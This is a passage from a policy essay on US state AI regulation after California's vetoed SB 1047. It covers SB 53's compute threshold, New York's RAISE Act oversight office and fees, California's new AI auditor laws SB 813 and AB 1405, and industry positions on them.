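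If the Legislature acts on the first report during 2027, an ordinary bill to change the threshold will take effect in January 2028, 27 months after Newsom signed SB 53. On Reason's figure, a developer could by then use about 3.1 × 10^25 operations to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in September 2025. Critics in 2024 had feared that an office could change the threshold too easily, but a year later a free-market organisation worried that nobody could change it quickly enough. It proposed tying the definition to national and international standards, which would avoid giving a state official discretion over the threshold.

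Reason also warned that the quarterly summaries would become "bureaucratic sludge", since companies must file them even when nothing has changed. The Division would have handled the same kind of paperwork, and moving the files to another agency does not reduce it.

Other critics from 2024 were divided. Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House earlier that year, wrote in August 2025 that SB 53's drafters had respected technical reality and shown some restraint. The changes from SB 1047 had made a real difference to him. Chamber of Progress still lobbied against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz objected mainly to states regulating how companies develop models, and wanted Congress to set a single national rule. Both opposed a state law, with or without an agency.

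### New York's oversight office

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators had agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

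The amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* copies SB 53's compute threshold, revenue test and definition of catastrophic risk. Reason had criticised New York's earlier version because its thresholds differed from California's, and the amendments largely removed that difference. But New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, as SB 1047 would have done.

New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, to run the law. The office receives incident reports and quarterly summaries, may pass them to other public bodies, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. From 2028 it must report each year to the Governor and legislative leaders.

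The New York office is the closest equivalent to the Division in any of these laws, and in some respects it is stronger. The Division could not fine anyone, but the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the act, lets the office fine a company $1,000 a day, after a hearing, for failing to file a disclosure statement or correct false information in one. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one.

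A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its share of the fees. This is closer to registering a business than to licensing a reactor, though it sounds like the "permission" that R Street had wrongly attributed to SB 1047. The statement mainly gives the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the section lists no grounds on which the office could refuse one. The office can, however, decide what further information the statement must contain.

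The fees resemble the Division's. Large developers pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the act, including indirect costs, but the section does not specify what the shares are proportional to. Suppose six companies pay for an office that costs $9 million a year, the Department of Technology's 2024 estimate for the Division and CalCompute together. Equal shares would be $1.5 million each, or 0.3 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million. If the six companies together earned $1 trillion and paid in proportion to revenue, the same company would owe $4,500. Ball's worry about an implicit tax on AI is therefore a weak objection here, but the choice of formula would matter a good deal to the smallest company.

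The rulemaking power gives critics a better argument. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the office can write regulations to implement the act, possibly including additional reporting or publication requirements. These regulations will bind developers, whereas by July 2024 SB 1047 only required them to consider the Division's guidance. But the power concerns disclosure, and Wiley does not mention any power to set safety standards for models.

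The department's history also supports the critics. In 2015 it used its general authority over finance to create a licence for virtual-currency businesses without a specific statute, and several exchanges stopped serving New Yorkers. An office in such a department might read its powers broadly. However, the new office is limited to a closed list of catastrophic harms, which is much narrower than the department's authority over financial products.

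Hochul signed the original act eight days after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. According to Government Technology, states that did not comply risked losing federal broadband money. The order also directed the US Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. It could not repeal a state law or close a state office, but it put pressure on the governors and legislators who decide whether to create one. New York created its office anyway, and the March amendments kept it.

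In November 2025 a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

### A California commission, proposed and removed

SB 813, by the Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney, would have created a broader body than the Division. The June 2026 version proposed a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission to set voluntary standards for auditing AI systems across many industries. The Governor would have appointed five members, and the other two would have been the Attorney General and the head of the state's accountancy board, or people they chose.

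CalChamber opposed this version unless legislators amended it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for a 1 July hearing, quotes CalChamber's argument that "no seven individuals" could have the expertise to judge standards in medicine, finance, transport and every other field where companies use AI. CalChamber also complained that the bill did not say whether the commission's standards would go through California's ordinary rulemaking procedure, with public notice and comment. It feared that the standards would become binding in practice without those safeguards.

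These were the same objections about expertise and guidance raised in 2024, and they had more force against this commission because its remit covered most of the economy, while the Division would have dealt with one narrow subject. The committee accepted part of the criticism and suggested that working groups of specialists draft the standards and that the commission adopt them through the formal procedure.

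CalChamber proposed relying instead on established standards bodies, which bring together thousands of specialists over many years. This would answer the complaint about seven people, but the process is slow. It also fits Hayek's argument poorly, because such a body still writes one standard for everyone, even if companies can choose whether to follow it.

The June version of SB 813 contained a small example of how a commission's remit can grow before it has hired anyone who could seek a wider role. Another bill, AB 1709, proposed an e-Safety Advisory Commission. If AB 1709 passed, SB 813 would have given that commission the AI standards work, simply to avoid having two commissions.

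On 24 August 2026, amendments removed the commission and the instructions to develop safety standards, and stated that no company had to hire an auditor to develop or use AI. The Senate, which had passed an earlier version 31 to 7, accepted the amended bill 37 to 0 on 30 August, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Because the amendments made several changes at once, it is unclear how many of those votes depended on removing the commission.

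The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, wrote to McNerney the next day to welcome the removal of the commission, but it still opposed the bill. It argued that California should not approve auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed auditing, and that the bill set too few minimum qualifications for them. These complaints conflict, since stricter qualifications would have required the state to make more decisions early. The association's answer was for California to adopt international accreditation rules instead of writing its own.

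### Who approves auditors

Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Both assign duties to GovOps, the agency that would have taken over the Division's powers under the final SB 1047.

SB 813 creates a category of auditor called an independent verification organisation. By January 2028 GovOps must publish the criteria for designating these auditors and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. GovOps must consider whether an applicant has competent staff, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay the auditor at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

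GovOps must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups resemble the confidential developer forums in SB 1047's early drafts, except that they include safety experts and GovOps must report the findings to the Legislature.

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covers a wider group. From January 2029, anyone conducting a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the internal controls an AI system needs to comply with state law, must first register with GovOps. The agency can also set annual fees, adopt regulations, investigate complaints, remove auditors from the register and refer them to the Attorney General, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

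Together these laws revive the accreditation duty that legislators took from the Division in July 2024, and extend it to AI systems of any size. However, as of July 2026, California had no law requiring anyone to buy an AI audit. The Assembly committee said that earlier proposals to require audits had failed, and suggested that what was missing was a system for deciding who could audit and by what standards. It relied on a letter from CalChamber and other trade groups, which had argued that California should wait because AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and lacked standards. The committee cited the same problems as a reason to build the system.

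The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported that GovOps expected an earlier draft of the bill to cost $5 million to $10 million a year for a public website, staff and complaint handling. The estimate for the Division and CalCompute together was $9 million. If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover $5 million, each would pay $100,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford more easily than a small group of AI specialists.

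In 2025 the California Board of Accountancy warned that AB 1405 could create overlapping regulation. The final act exempts licensed accountants from some of its reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions, and sends complaints about them to their own board. A public choice theorist would see this as an organised profession protecting its position, as Stigler predicted. A more generous explanation is that accountants already follow strict independence rules and did not need a second set. Both explanations could be true, and under either one the exemption gives established firms an advantage.

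### Whether voluntary audits stay voluntary

The Business Software Alliance's most substantial objection concerned lawsuits. Under SB 813, when someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard "identified" under the act is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The association pointed out that the bill did not explain who formally identifies a standard or how.

Suppose Alder hires a designated auditor and a competitor does not. If both companies' models later cause similar harm, Alder can show the jury its audit, and the competitor may have to explain why it has none. The association expected companies to buy audits defensively for this reason, and it asked legislators to state that lacking an audit could not by itself establish negligence. The final act says only that failing to follow a standard does not by itself create liability.

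Ball and Andreessen Horowitz had made this argument about official guidance under SB 1047. It is sound but incomplete, because a standard's influence depends on how seriously courts take it, and a jury can give an audit little weight if the auditor examined the wrong thing.

OpenAI supported both laws and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements based on models' capabilities. The Business Software Alliance, which lists OpenAI as a member, opposed both bills.

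### Anthropic's return to the idea of a regulator

The largest change since 2024 came from Anthropic, whose letter had done the most to remove the Division. In a June 2026 essay, quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. He wanted qualified third parties to test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block or reverse a release that did not meet high safety standards.

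That is far more power than SB 1047 would have given the Division, which could not stop a release. Amodei had said in August 2024 that prescriptive rules might make sense in two or three years, so the change is consistent with his earlier position. Anthropic had argued then that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and it now thought the dangers had arrived. A critic who follows Stigler would point out instead that Anthropic had become one of the largest developers, and that mandatory testing is a smaller burden for a rich company than for a challenger. The essay does not settle which explanation matters more, though a wish to keep out rivals would not by itself explain a proposal that could also stop Anthropic's own releases.

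Other lawmakers were also moving towards compulsory audits. Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire outside auditors every year and gives the state's Attorney General and emergency agency access to the reports. In June 2026, two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would have a federal center license auditors and require large developers to hire one twice a year. The draft would give a national body much of the work California had considered giving to the Division. In 2024, ITIF had wanted that work done at the national level.

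### The evidence by December 2026

There is still no operating record against which to test the 2024 predictions about whether a specialised state office would attract competent staff, keep its fees low and stay within its subject. New York's office cannot charge fees or impose penalties under the RAISE Act before January 2027. GovOps has until 2028 to set its criteria for verification organisations and until 2029 to open the auditor register.

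SB 53 is the only one of these laws to have been in force for most of a year, and it offers little evidence on the question. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to send the Legislature its first summary of incidents until January 2027. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot count them before then. The Department of Technology's report on the law's definitions is also due on 1 January 2027. The department took public comments until 1 June 2026, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listed no finished report by August. SB 53 has no office like the Division, so even vigorous enforcement by the Attorney General would reveal little about how such an office would behave.

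The clearest growth in state powers since 2024 came when the Legislature gave GovOps authority over auditors of many kinds of AI, not just the few models SB 1047 covered. GovOps had never received the powers in SB 1047, which was vetoed. This fits the reply to Ball that legislators can widen regulation whether or not a specialised office exists. But an office with its own staff might have asked for more, so this doesn't refute him.

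New York will provide a better test of Ball's theory. The office must include any changes it recommends to the act in its annual report, so a request for a wider remit would appear there. The theory would gain support if the office proposed rules on subjects such as schooling or professional advice, especially after pressure from teachers or lawyers. Its regulations would show whether extra reporting requirements stayed close to catastrophic risk, and the yearly assessments charged to developers would show how quickly its costs grew.
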